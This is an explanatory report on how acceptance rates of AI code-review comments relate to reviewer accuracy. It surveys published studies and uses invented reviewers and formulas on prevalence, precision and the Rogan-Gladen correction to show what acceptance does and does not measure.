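# What the acceptance rate of AI review comments shows about reviewer accuracy, and how to measure that accuracy directly

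## What does an AI reviewer do, and what kinds of mistake can it make?

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before the change takes effect. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe it as peer review of changes to a codebase (the full body of a program's source files). Its aims include finding defects and spreading knowledge of the code through a team. It grew out of code inspection, a heavier procedure in which people with fixed roles met to go through the code together. Modern review mostly happens in writing, a few comments at a time. An AI reviewer is a language-model system that does part of this job by examining a piece of work and reporting faults in it.

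### From pull request to comment

The unit of review is the pull request, an author's proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared codebase. On GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, the author first makes the changes on a branch, a separate version of the code. Opening a pull request then shows colleagues the diff, the line-by-line difference between the branch and the main version. The page also includes the author's description, the discussion and the results of automated tests, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Once reviewers approve the change and the tests pass, someone merges it into the main version.

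Reviewers can write general remarks, but inline comments, which they attach to a line or several consecutive lines in the diff, matter most here. GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* describes how an inline comment can include a suggested edit for the author to apply.

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, a post about the AI reviewer in the company's coding assistant, Copilot, gives one example. The code under review requests data from an outside service and tries again if the service replies with error code 429, which means the program has sent too many requests. The reply sometimes includes a header stating how long to wait. Copilot warned that without the header the program could retry forever, and suggested limiting the number of attempts and pausing between them.

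An author who receives this comment can commit the suggested edit as is, or write a different fix and push that to the branch. GitHub's *Resolving reviews* also covers feedback outside the scope of the change, for which the author can open a separate issue (a ticket for later work) and leave the code alone. The author can also disagree in a reply or ignore the comment. They may ignore it with good reason, because they know that this particular service always sends the header, or just because they are in a hurry. When the conversation is over, the author or anyone with write access to the repository can mark it resolved, which collapses it whether or not any code has changed.

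Most comments from AI reviewers get no reply. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 inline conversations from 300 open-source projects. Of the conversations that an AI agent started, 85–87% ended with the agent's first comment. When humans reviewed human-written code, nearly half of the conversations went through several rounds. Anyone studying what code authors thought of AI comments must therefore rely mostly on what happened to the code afterward.

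AI reviewers differ in what they do before commenting. Most early tools gave a language model only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. This was quick, but a change can look fine by itself and break code in another file. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its own pull requests. The model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. Even with such tools, AI reviewers mostly read code rather than run it. In the tests in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best model ran code in fewer than a tenth of its turns, and some agents relied on misleading descriptions of the change.

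Many comments don't allege a fault. Zhong and colleagues classed over 95% of AI comments as either defect detection or code improvement, and code improvement includes changes to the clarity and style of code that already works. A suggestion to rename a variable may be welcome, but no fact about how the program behaves would make it right or wrong. It is therefore cleaner to count a reviewer's mistakes only among comments that allege a fault, which this report calls flags. A flag is true if the fault is real and false if it isn't.

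AI reviewers of scientific papers work in much the same way, with a manuscript in place of a diff. They read the text, and perhaps the data and supplementary files, and report problems such as a sign error in a derivation or a sample size that differs between the abstract and the results. Each report points to a place in the paper, and the authors can correct the passage, rebut the objection or ignore it. The main practical difference is that papers rarely come with an equivalent of a test suite, so an expert may need hours to settle whether an alleged error is real. Peer review also involves judging novelty and importance, which is separate from finding errors.

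### Four outcomes

Suppose, for simplicity, that every code change is either faulty or sound, that the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass, and that a flag on a faulty change identifies the actual fault. Real reviews are more complicated. Copilot averages about five comments per review, and a comment on a faulty change may point to the wrong line. With these simplifications, a review has four possible outcomes. The table counts them for an invented reviewer, reviewer A, which has examined 1,000 changes, 200 of them faulty.

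| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 160 (fault flagged) | 40 (fault missed) | 200 |
| **Sound** | 80 (sound work flagged) | 720 (sound work passed) | 800 |
| **Total** | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Reviewer A flags 160 of the 200 faulty changes, so its *sensitivity* (also called recall or hit rate) is 160/200, or 80%. It also flags 80 of the 800 sound changes, so its *false-positive rate* is 80/800, or 10%. Instead of the false-positive rate, medical researchers often report *specificity*, the share of sound items that are not flagged, which is 90% here.

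*Precision*, the figure a developer notices, is the share of flags that are true. For reviewer A, it is 160/240, or about 67%, so about two in three of its flags point to something that needs fixing.

Precision depends on more than the reviewer, though. It also depends on *prevalence*, the share of the reviewed items that are faulty, which is 20% in the table. With π for prevalence, S for sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate,

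$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi S}{\pi S + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose reviewer A works for a careful team, whose changes are faulty only 5% of the time. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty changes in every 1,000 and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so its precision drops to 40/135, or about 30%. The same reviewer would have a precision of 89% on a careless team, where half of all changes are faulty.

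The share of changes that the reviewer gets right is a misleading summary of the table, because a tool that never flags anything can also score well. The reviewer gets 880 of 1,000 changes right, or 88%, and the silent tool would get 80% of the same changes right. On the careful team's changes, the silent tool would get 95% right and reviewer A only 89.5%, even though reviewer A finds four in five faults and the silent tool finds none.

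A sensitivity of 80% is generous but within the range of published results. The best agent in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before merging, and 64.2% of those that humans found only afterwards. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest systems detected only about a third of known defects. The two benchmarks use different bugs, so the difference in detection rates may have little to do with the reviewers. Still, the "fault missed" cell can evidently be much larger than it is for reviewer A.

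The two kinds of mistake also differ in who notices them. A false flag wastes an author's time on the spot, and a team that sees enough of them will stop reading the comments. A missed fault costs nothing on the day. It may turn up months later as an outage, or never. Trębacz and colleagues put the case for a cautious reviewer in terms of the expected value of showing someone a finding:

$$pB - V - (1-p)D$$

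Suppose, with made-up numbers, that catching a fault saves 60 minutes, checking any flag takes 10, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. At a precision of 67%, the average flag from reviewer A saves about 23 minutes. On the careful team, where precision is 30%, the average flag loses about 6. The calculation subtracts nothing for a missed fault, but the team doesn't get the saving it would have made by catching it.

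OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust. GitHub has a similar policy, "Silence is better than noise", and Copilot posts no comment in 29% of its reviews. Some of the changes in those reviews will have been sound and others presumably had faults that Copilot missed, but a developer who receives no comments can't tell from the review which is the case.

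An acceptance rate is the share of flags that people act on, under a stated rule for what counts as acting. Its denominator is the "Flagged" column, which is 240 changes for reviewer A. The other 760 changes, whether missed faults or sound work that rightly passed, don't affect the rate. If they contained 340 faults instead of 40, the reviewer's sensitivity would be 160/500, or 32%, but authors would have seen the same 240 flags and could have accepted the same ones.

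An acceptance rate also differs from precision, because people act on some false flags and ignore some true ones. Published rates range from 16.6% of AI code suggestions in Zhong and colleagues' sample to 52.7% of comments at OpenAI, but these figures use different counting rules. A high rate could come from a reviewer that is good at telling faulty code from sound code, or from one that comments only on the most blatant faults.

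### More code, fewer human readers

These distinctions matter more now that AI comments are a routine part of code review rather than an occasional addition to careful human reading. Copilot alone accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. They found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and about 82% had used AI for review themselves.

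AI also writes a growing share of the code under review. Over 40% of the GitHub pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which draws on GitHub's annual report.

Sometimes AI systems both write and review the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. These were only 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify, but they treat the count as a lower bound. In roughly 208,000 of the 248,641, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agent-written pull requests in popular repositories with any recorded review, 59% had reviews from agents only, though a human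 may have read some of them without leaving a comment. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

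A fault that the AI reviewer misses is more likely to reach the product if no human reads the change. Even when humans do read it, many are looking for other things. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of those asked said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees trusted AI review to clear up many of the defects and worried less about looking for defects themselves. This division of labour is sensible if the AI reviewer's sensitivity is high.

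Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. How much a clean review lowers the chance of a fault depends on the column of passed changes, which acceptance rates leave out. When reviewer A passes a change, the chance that the change is faulty falls from 20% to 40/760, about 5%. In the variant with 340 missed faults, it falls only from 50% to 45%, so a clean review is almost no evidence that the change is sound. Both versions could have the same acceptance rate.

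How much does the share of comments that people accept show about an AI reviewer's ability to tell faulty work from sound work, and how can an evaluator measure that ability directly?

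## How is acceptance counted, and what rates have been found?

GitHub records commits, replies, closed conversations and merges, but not whether an author agreed with a review comment. Anyone calculating an acceptance rate therefore has to decide which of these to count as acceptance, and researchers haven't settled on one. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists five outcomes that industrial studies of AI review have taken as evidence of usefulness, including whether a generated edit reached production, how long the conversation took to close, and whether a human reviewer passed the comment on to the author.

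### The rules in use

The easiest rule counts a comment as accepted once someone marks its conversation resolved. GitHub stores this as a yes-or-no field, which makes the rule practical for very large samples. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 54,713 comments. But people can also resolve a conversation because they disagree with the comment or want to tidy the page before a merge, and AI agents can resolve one too. To study which comments humans had found useful, Cynthia and colleagues first removed those that an agent had resolved, about 3% of the total. The rule also misses comments when the code's author makes the fix but never resolves the conversation.

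A change to the code is better evidence of acceptance than a click, but only if the change is related to the comment, and often it isn't. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied AI reviewers that run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating repository tasks. Developers modified the file in question after 49.7% of comments from one tool, ai-codereviewer, but when the researchers compared the modifications with the comments, they found that developers had acted on only 6.5% of the comments. For another tool, ai-pr-reviewer, the two figures were 42.5% and 19.2%. Counting modified files would therefore rank ai-codereviewer higher, even though developers acted on a larger share of ai-pr-reviewer's comments.

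Checking the exact line instead of the whole file removes some of these coincidences but not all. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity that isn't positive, but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the developer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated without changing what the code does. The next edit blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through. A third edit moves the check into a helper function and fixes the problem, but a later change to the helper brings it back. A rule that looks for changed lines would count the comment as accepted at the reformatting and never revise that.

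Alenezi built artificial histories of this sort for 441 review concerns in small Python programs. When the problem was still present, the changed-line rule classed it as resolved 72.9% of the time. The figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on GitHub, where the mix of edits is different. The rule can also miss a real fix if the author corrects the fault in another part of the program and leaves the commented line unchanged.

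If a comment includes a suggested edit, a researcher can check whether the committed code moved closer to it. Zhong and colleagues treat each piece of code as a set of terms and measure the similarity of two pieces as the number of terms they share divided by the size of the larger set. A suggestion can count as adopted only if someone changed the line and the new code is more similar to the suggestion than to the original.

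Suppose a program contains the line `wait(header)`, which pauses for the time given in a header from an outside service. The reviewer points out that the header may be missing and suggests `wait(header or 60)`, which defaults to 60 seconds. The author commits `wait(min(header, 60))`. Ignoring punctuation, the new line shares three of its four terms with the suggestion (a similarity of 0.75) and two with the original (0.5), so the suggestion passes the test. But the new line only caps the wait at 60 seconds and still doesn't handle a missing header.

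Suppose the author agrees with the reviewer but would rather stop the program, and replaces the line with `raise RateLimitError`. The new line shares no terms with either version, so the suggestion fails the test even though the comment led to a fix. The test also can't assess comments without a suggested edit. In Zhong and colleagues' data, these were 43% of the conversations that AI agents started and 79% of those that humans started.

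Zhong and colleagues also require that no later commit undoes the change and that someone merges the pull request. This excludes suggestions that an author tried and then dropped. But if an author applies ten good suggestions and then abandons the pull request because the project no longer wants the feature, all ten count as unadopted.

Researchers can also count acceptance from developers' replies. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.1 to sort replies to CodeRabbit into acceptance, rejection and discussion with other people. The model agreed fairly well with the researchers' own labels on a sample (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A reply such as "I opened issue #9080" can reveal an acceptance that leaves no other trace in the pull request. But this method also counts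 a promise to fix something as an acceptance, even if nobody keeps it.

The model was also instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it agreed with the comment or called in another person, so a reply that only asked CodeRabbit a question was presumably counted as a rejection too. The calculation excludes comments that got no reply.

### The rates

With all their conditions applied, Zhong and colleagues found that people adopted 16.6% of 88,011 code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of 25,673 from human reviewers. They also report a looser measure, which counts any related code change, for conversations that ended with the first reviewer's comments. On human-written code, this gives 24.5% for AI reviewers and 47.6% for human reviewers. The human rate is 3.4 times the AI rate by the first measure and 1.9 times by the second. The human rate is probably lower by the second measure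 partly because that measure isn't limited to suggested edits, and many human comments don't ask for a change. Nearly a third of human comments on human-written code were questions meant to clarify the code or its purpose.

Sun and colleagues compared 4,486 comments from four AI tools with 1,166 comments that humans made in the same 51 repositories over the same periods. One language model judged whether each comment contained a specific suggestion, and a second judged whether anyone had carried it out, at least in part, before the merge. Developers acted on 60.0% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. These tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families and often posted vague advice or plain summaries of the code, so the rates are a poor guide to current AI reviewers. The researchers kept only comments in English, which excluded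 three-quarters of the otherwise eligible AI comments.

The acceptance rates in the same data depend on which comments are counted. The 19.2% rate for ai-pr-reviewer, an early CodeRabbit tool, includes all its comments, 23% of which made no specific suggestion. Counting only specific suggestions with a clear outcome raises its rate to 25.7% and the human rate from 60% to about 79%.

Studies that count closed conversations tend to report much higher rates. Across the 341 Python repositories in Cynthia and colleagues' sample, people resolved 72.9% of the comments from Copilot, 67.2% of those from Anysphere's coding assistant Cursor, and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. Alenezi cites a similar rate, 73.8%, from a deployment at the manufacturer Beko. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* reports a rate closer to 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which flags violations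 of the company's written best practices.

Copilot's higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that it was right more often than the other two agents, because it made different kinds of comments. Of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex, 88% concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot more often commented on things like documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Across the three agents, people accepted about 67% of comments on functional problems and 74% of comments on maintainability. That 7-point difference may explain some of Copilot's 18-point lead, but it can't explain all of it.

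Lin and colleagues began with 332,693 CodeRabbit comments from 239 repositories and kept the 31,073 that had a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, rejected 56.3% and took 7.3% to a colleague for discussion. The 11,297 accepted comments are 3.4% of all the comments CodeRabbit posted. If developers had also acted on every comment they didn't answer, the overall rate would be about 94%. Neither figure is plausible, but the replies alone can't narrow the range between them. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years. CodeRabbit may have improved, or developers may have changed which comments they answered.

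Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, counted merged pull requests instead of accepted comments. AI coding agents had written all the pull requests in the sample. People merged 127 of 281 (45.2%) when only automated reviewers had commented, and 804 of 1,176 (68.4%) when only humans had. The automated reviewers included static analysers, which check code without running it, as well as language models.

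Chowdhury and colleagues blame part of the gap on noisy comments. They searched the comments for keywords that indicate serious problems and found few in most of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated reviews. However, they didn't do the same for merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. A human comment is also a sign that somebody on the project cares about the change, which could itself make a merge more likely. Merge rate is an odd way to judge a reviewer, because correctly finding a fatal flaw makes a merge less likely.

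| Study | What counts | Out of | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Specific suggestion carried out, at least in part | All comments in the sample | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Code moves closer to the suggestion and survives to the merge | Suggested edits | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Any related code change | Conversations on human-written code that end with the first reviewer | 24.5% | 47.6% |
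| Lin and colleagues | Reply that agrees | Comments with a reply | 36.4% | – |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Merge | Pull requests written by AI agents | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Conversation marked resolved | All comments in the sample | 54.8–72.9% | – |

Much of the spread in the AI column probably comes from how acceptance is counted. For ai-codereviewer, counting suggestions carried out instead of modified files lowers the rate from 49.7% to 6.5%, for the same tool, comments and authors. The gap between 16.6% and 72.9% also looks more like a difference in rules than in reviewers. Both figures come from established open-source projects on GitHub, and Copilot is one of the agents behind the lower figure. Counting toward the lower figure requires a particular edit to survive until the merge, whereas the higher figure requires only that someone close the conversation, which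 takes one click.

CodeRabbit appears in the table twice, with 19.2% for its early tool and 36.4% for its later product. The first rate is a share of all comments and the second is a share of comments with a reply, so the increase isn't evidence that the later product is better, though it may well be.

Still, differences in counting rules can't explain all the variation in acceptance rates. Sun and colleagues applied one rule to all four tools and found that the best tool's rate was about twenty times the worst's. Human comments also had higher acceptance rates than AI comments under every rule that researchers applied to both. But none of these studies applied all the rules to the same set of comments, so we can't reliably tell how much of the variation comes from the rules, the tools or the projects.

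### Why comments go unaccepted

The remaining comments were not all wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that people had answered but not adopted, and judged 28.7% to be incorrect because the edit would break the build or conflict with the rest of the project. In another 24.0%, the developer had applied a different fix. A further 16.4% were unnecessary, often because the code already handled the problem, and in 10.2% the developer preferred another style or implementation. In 11.2%, the developer claimed to have fixed the issue but the researchers found no matching commit, so either the developer was mistaken or the search missed the fix.

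By their own account, developers had acted on the comment in about a third of these "unadopted" cases. If people fixed the problem another way in 24.0% of all the cases where they didn't adopt an AI suggestion, then about 37% of suggestions would have led to some kind of fix, more than twice the published adoption rate.

Cynthia and colleagues found something similar when they read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, about a quarter, the developer had accepted the comment. Some had written "Done" or "Fixed" and left the conversation open, and others had dealt with the problem in a later commit. Incorrect suggestions accounted for only 67 discussions. Developers most often rejected a comment because they had written the code that way on purpose, which happened in 112 discussions.

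This last category mixes true and false flags. In one case, an agent flagged an alert for taking too long to disappear, but the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour, so the flag was false. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which CodeRabbit flagged missing error handling in a new function. The flag was true, but the developer chose not to add the error handling yet because the project was still a prototype.

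Of the 17,500 rejections in Lin and colleagues' sample, 43.3% were for false positives, 10.0% for suggestions outside the scope of the pull request and 4.7% for redundant ones. The other 42.0% were for suggestions that the researchers considered valid but that clashed with a deliberate trade-off or a personal preference. Two sets of comments can have almost the same rejection rate but contain different shares of bad advice. Developers rejected 56.2% of comments about function and 56.7% of those about maintainability, but they rejected 35.1% of the comments about function as invalid, compared with 25.1% of those about maintainability.

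Incorrect suggestions make up 14% of the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, 29% of the sample from Zhong and colleagues, and 43% of the rejections in Lin and colleagues' data, counting only false positives. These shares aren't really comparable. Cynthia and colleagues' 470 discussions include 114 acceptances, which a set of rejections leaves out. Lin and colleagues also had their model assign each rejection one of five reasons, which didn't include "the developer fixed it another way".

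All of these reasons come from replies, and only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia and colleagues' sample, or about 7%, got one. People may reply mainly to explain a refusal and fix the code without replying when they agree, which would make AI comments look worse than they are. Or they may answer only the comments that seem worth answering and skip the obvious nonsense, which would make AI comments look better than they are. For the other 14,596 comments, nobody knows whether the author disagreed, fixed the problem later or never read the comment.

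## What does an acceptance rate reveal about a reviewer's accuracy?

An accepted flag is either a true flag that someone acted on or a false flag that someone acted on anyway. Let $a_1$ be the share of true flags that people accept and $a_0$ the share of false flags that they accept. These two numbers are a team's acceptance habits, and they connect the acceptance rate to precision:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \text{precision} \times a_1 + (1 - \text{precision}) \times a_0$$

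Suppose reviewer A's team accepts 75% of true flags and 15% of false ones. A careful team could have these rates, since people leave real faults alone in a prototype and sometimes add an unnecessary check because that is quicker than arguing. Of reviewer A's 240 flags, 160 are true, and the team accepts 120 of those. It also accepts 12 of the 80 false flags, so the acceptance rate is 132/240, or 55%.

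Precision itself depends on prevalence (π), sensitivity (S) and the false-positive rate (F), so the full formula is

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\pi S a_1 + (1-\pi) F a_0}{\pi S + (1-\pi) F}$$

Only S and F describe the reviewer. Prevalence describes the code, while $a_1$ and $a_0$ depend on the people who respond to the comments and on the rule for what counts as accepting. Counting every closed conversation as an acceptance raises both $a_1$ and $a_0$, and requiring an edit to survive until the merge lowers them.

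### Different reviewers, same rate

A second invented reviewer, reviewer B, checks the same 1,000 changes for the same team, with a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. It flags 40 of the 200 faulty changes and 20 of the 800 sound ones, so its precision is 40/60, or 67%. The team accepts 30 of its true flags and 3 of its false ones, so its acceptance rate is 33/60, or 55%. Reviewer A has the same precision and acceptance rate but finds 160 of the faulty changes, four times as many as reviewer B.

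Reviewer B is more cautious than reviewer A, and it is also worse at telling faulty code from sound code. Reviewer A scores about 2.1 and reviewer B about 1.1 on d′, the standard measure of discrimination in signal detection theory.

Many other reviewers would have the same rate. An ROC plot, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, shows each reviewer as a point. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

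$$\frac{S}{F} = \frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With a precision of 67% and a prevalence of 20%, the right-hand side is 2 × 4 = 8. Precision and prevalence together therefore determine the ratio of sensitivity to the false-positive rate, but not either rate on its own. The points with a given ratio form a straight line through the origin, as *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) shows for hospital alarms that must meet a minimum precision. Reviewers A and B are both on the line for a ratio of 8. The same line includes a reviewer that catches one fault in a hundred and almost never flags sound code, and a reviewer that catches every fault and flags 12.5% of sound changes. On this team, all four have an acceptance rate of 55%.

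A team that chooses the reviewer with the higher share of useful comments can end up with the one that finds fewer bugs. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested two reviewers that ran on the same model, GPT-5.2, on 174 pull requests with a known bug in each. One read the change once, and the other also rechecked its own review for bugs it had missed. A language model judged 84% of the single-pass reviewer's comments useful and 66% of the other's, but the single-pass reviewer found 47 of the bugs and the other found 57. A developer might not accept a comment that the model judged useful, and a useful comment could be about something other than the known bug.

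### What moves the rate

The table changes one thing at a time for reviewer A.

| Change | Precision | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 55% |
| Sensitivity of 40% instead of 80% | 50% | 45% |
| False-positive rate of 5% instead of 10% | 80% | 63% |
| Prevalence of 5% instead of 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Prevalence of 50% instead of 20% | 89% | 68% |
| Team accepts 95% of true flags and 60% of false ones | 67% | 83% |

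Halving reviewer A's sensitivity lowers its acceptance rate by 10 points. Moving reviewer A, unchanged, to a team that writes careful code lowers the rate by 22 points, and moving it to a team that agrees with almost everything raises the rate by 28. Someone who saw only the rates would conclude that the reviewer on the agreeable team was by far the best of the six.

In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value, and its dependence on prevalence is well known. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to gathering evidence for new medical tests, warns against comparing tests by their predictive values unless the populations are similar.

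Sensitivity and specificity would probably change along with prevalence, though. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a test with a fixed threshold in a population that gets healthier overall. In that model, sensitivity falls and specificity rises as the disease gets rarer. Something similar could happen on a careful team, because its few remaining faults may be subtle and its sound code may give a reviewer less to object to. The 33% in the table is therefore only a rough guide to what reviewer A would get on such a team.

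Developers differ a lot in how often they act on review comments, even within the same projects. Sun and colleagues found that developers who were new to a project acted on 16% of valid comments, while the most experienced contributors acted on 3.3%. Newcomers may write code with more faults, so habit may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a reviewer's acceptance rate could vary nearly fivefold with the seniority of the developers whose code it reviews.

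### From acceptance back to precision

Anyone who knows a team's habits can run the calculation backwards:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

For reviewer A, this is (0.55 − 0.15)/(0.75 − 0.15), or 67%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here the developer's decision is the imperfect test, and it tests whether a flag is true. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to answers graded by a language model.

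The correction can greatly change a result and leave it very uncertain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

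The formula fails if $a_1$ equals $a_0$. A team that accepts 60% of all flags, whether true or false, has an acceptance rate of 60% whatever the reviewer's precision, so the rate gives no information about precision. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are close, a small error in the acceptance rate becomes a much larger error in the estimated precision. With 240 flags, reviewer A's 55% acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way from chance alone. Dividing by 0.6, the difference between $a_1$ and $a_0$, turns that into about 10 points of precision, which is tolerable. On a team that accepts 60% of true flags and 50% of false ones, the divisor would be 0.1, and the same margin would become more than 60 points.

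Using the wrong habits is a worse problem, because the resulting estimate can look plausible. Applying the 75% and 15% to the agreeable team's 83% acceptance rate gives a precision of 114%, which is impossible, so the evaluator can tell that something is wrong. But if the agreeable team also writes careful code, with a prevalence of 5%, Reviewer A's precision is 30% and its acceptance rate is 70%. The same mistaken habits then give an estimated precision of 92%.

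Comparisons between reviewers are especially prone to error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines evaluations that measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct the scores of two different models. On a set of biology questions, one judge separated right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. In the worst failure, the corrected comparison ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. An evaluator comparing two AI reviewers would run the same risk by assuming that developers accept correct comments at the same rate for both reviewers, and likewise for incorrect comments.

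Treating an acceptance rate as a reviewer's precision assumes that developers accept every true flag and no false ones. Zhao makes this assumption in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, which reports that when Cursor launched its AI reviewer Bugbot out of beta, developers resolved 52% of the bugs it identified before merging their code, "indicating the rest were false positives". If those developers accepted true and false flags at the same rates as reviewer A's team, 52% would mean a precision of 62%. Developers' replies to other AI reviewers also show that many unaccepted comments are correct.

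Zhao also ranks six reviewers by the share of their comments that developers had addressed by the merge, as judged by a language model. Bugbot leads with 78%, followed by Greptile with 63%. Copilot has 47% and Codex 45%. Cursor is ranking its own product, Bugbot. Each reviewer's figure also comes from the public repositories where people had chosen to use it, so the code and the developers' habits may differ as much as the reviewers do. When Cynthia and colleagues counted closed conversations in Python repositories, Copilot ranked above Cursor.

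### The case for acceptance

Acceptance is still worth measuring, because even a correct comment prevents nothing if everyone ignores it. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) call an issue an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it. This includes reports of real faults that developers don't act on because they don't understand them, but excludes mistaken reports that prompt someone to make the code more readable. Google required checks that comment during code review to keep effective false positives below 10%.

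In May 2009, Google's engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for likely bugs in Java programs. Of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, they filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 16%. Many of the warnings were about actual bugs that weren't important enough to fix. A measure of precision would count all of those warnings as correct, but it isn't obvious that the tool deserved credit for any of them.

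*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes an even clearer case. The team behind Infer, another bug finder, first ran it overnight and assigned developers 20 to 30 issues. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the issues. When the team had Infer post its reports as comments during code review, the fix rate rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and the share of false reports were the same. If at least 80% of the reports were true, developers must have gone from fixing almost no true reports to fixing more than 60% of them. The developers explained that they were already thinking about the code when the comment arrived, and that it concerned a change they had just made.

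Infer's accuracy was of little use to Facebook until people acted on its reports, and the fix rate measured how often they did. That made it useless as a measure of accuracy, since it rose from near zero to 70% while accuracy stayed the same.

Acceptance data also take almost no effort to collect and come from real work. Zhao's figure for Bugbot covers 50,310 pull requests, far more than any team of experts could check by hand. Trębacz said in a talk that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. An author knows what the code is for but can still find the decision hard. Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code, then discovering that the reviewer was right after an hour of digging, which is more time than most authors will spend.

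### Comparing two versions on the same teams

A company can remove much of the confounding by randomly assigning each pull request to one of two versions of its reviewer, so that both versions review the same kind of code from the same people. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* describes a similar design in large medical screening trials, where researchers randomise people to a new test or the standard one. If people treat both versions' flags alike, the difference in acceptance equals the difference in precision multiplied by $a_1 - a_0$. On reviewer A's team, a 6-point gain in acceptance would mean a 10-point gain in precision. As long as people accept true flags more often than false ones, the company can tell which version is more precise without knowing how often they accept each kind.

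But people may respond differently to the two versions' flags. Suppose a new version of reviewer A writes with more confidence, so that the team accepts 80% of its true flags and 35% of its false ones. Reviewer A's acceptance rate rises from 55% to 62%, even though its precision falls from 67% to 60%. Randomisation can't correct for this, because the more confident writing is part of what differs between the versions.

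Some companies also check for side effects. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), a study at Meta, measured how long reviews took as well as the share of AI-written fixes that code authors applied. Timing reviews would expose a tool that gained acceptance by wasting reviewers' time, but it wouldn't detect missed faults, and a randomised comparison of reviewers A and B would still end in a tie at 55%.

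If two reviewers have the same precision, the number of flags each posts shows which has the higher sensitivity. Suppose reviewer A posts 240 flags and reviewer B posts 60 on the same 1,000 changes. With equal precision, reviewer A has four times as many true flags. Because both reviewed the same code, reviewer A also has four times the sensitivity. Nobody has to look for faults in the changes that both reviewers passed. *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests* (2016) describes this property for medical tests, where doctors often follow up only the positive results.

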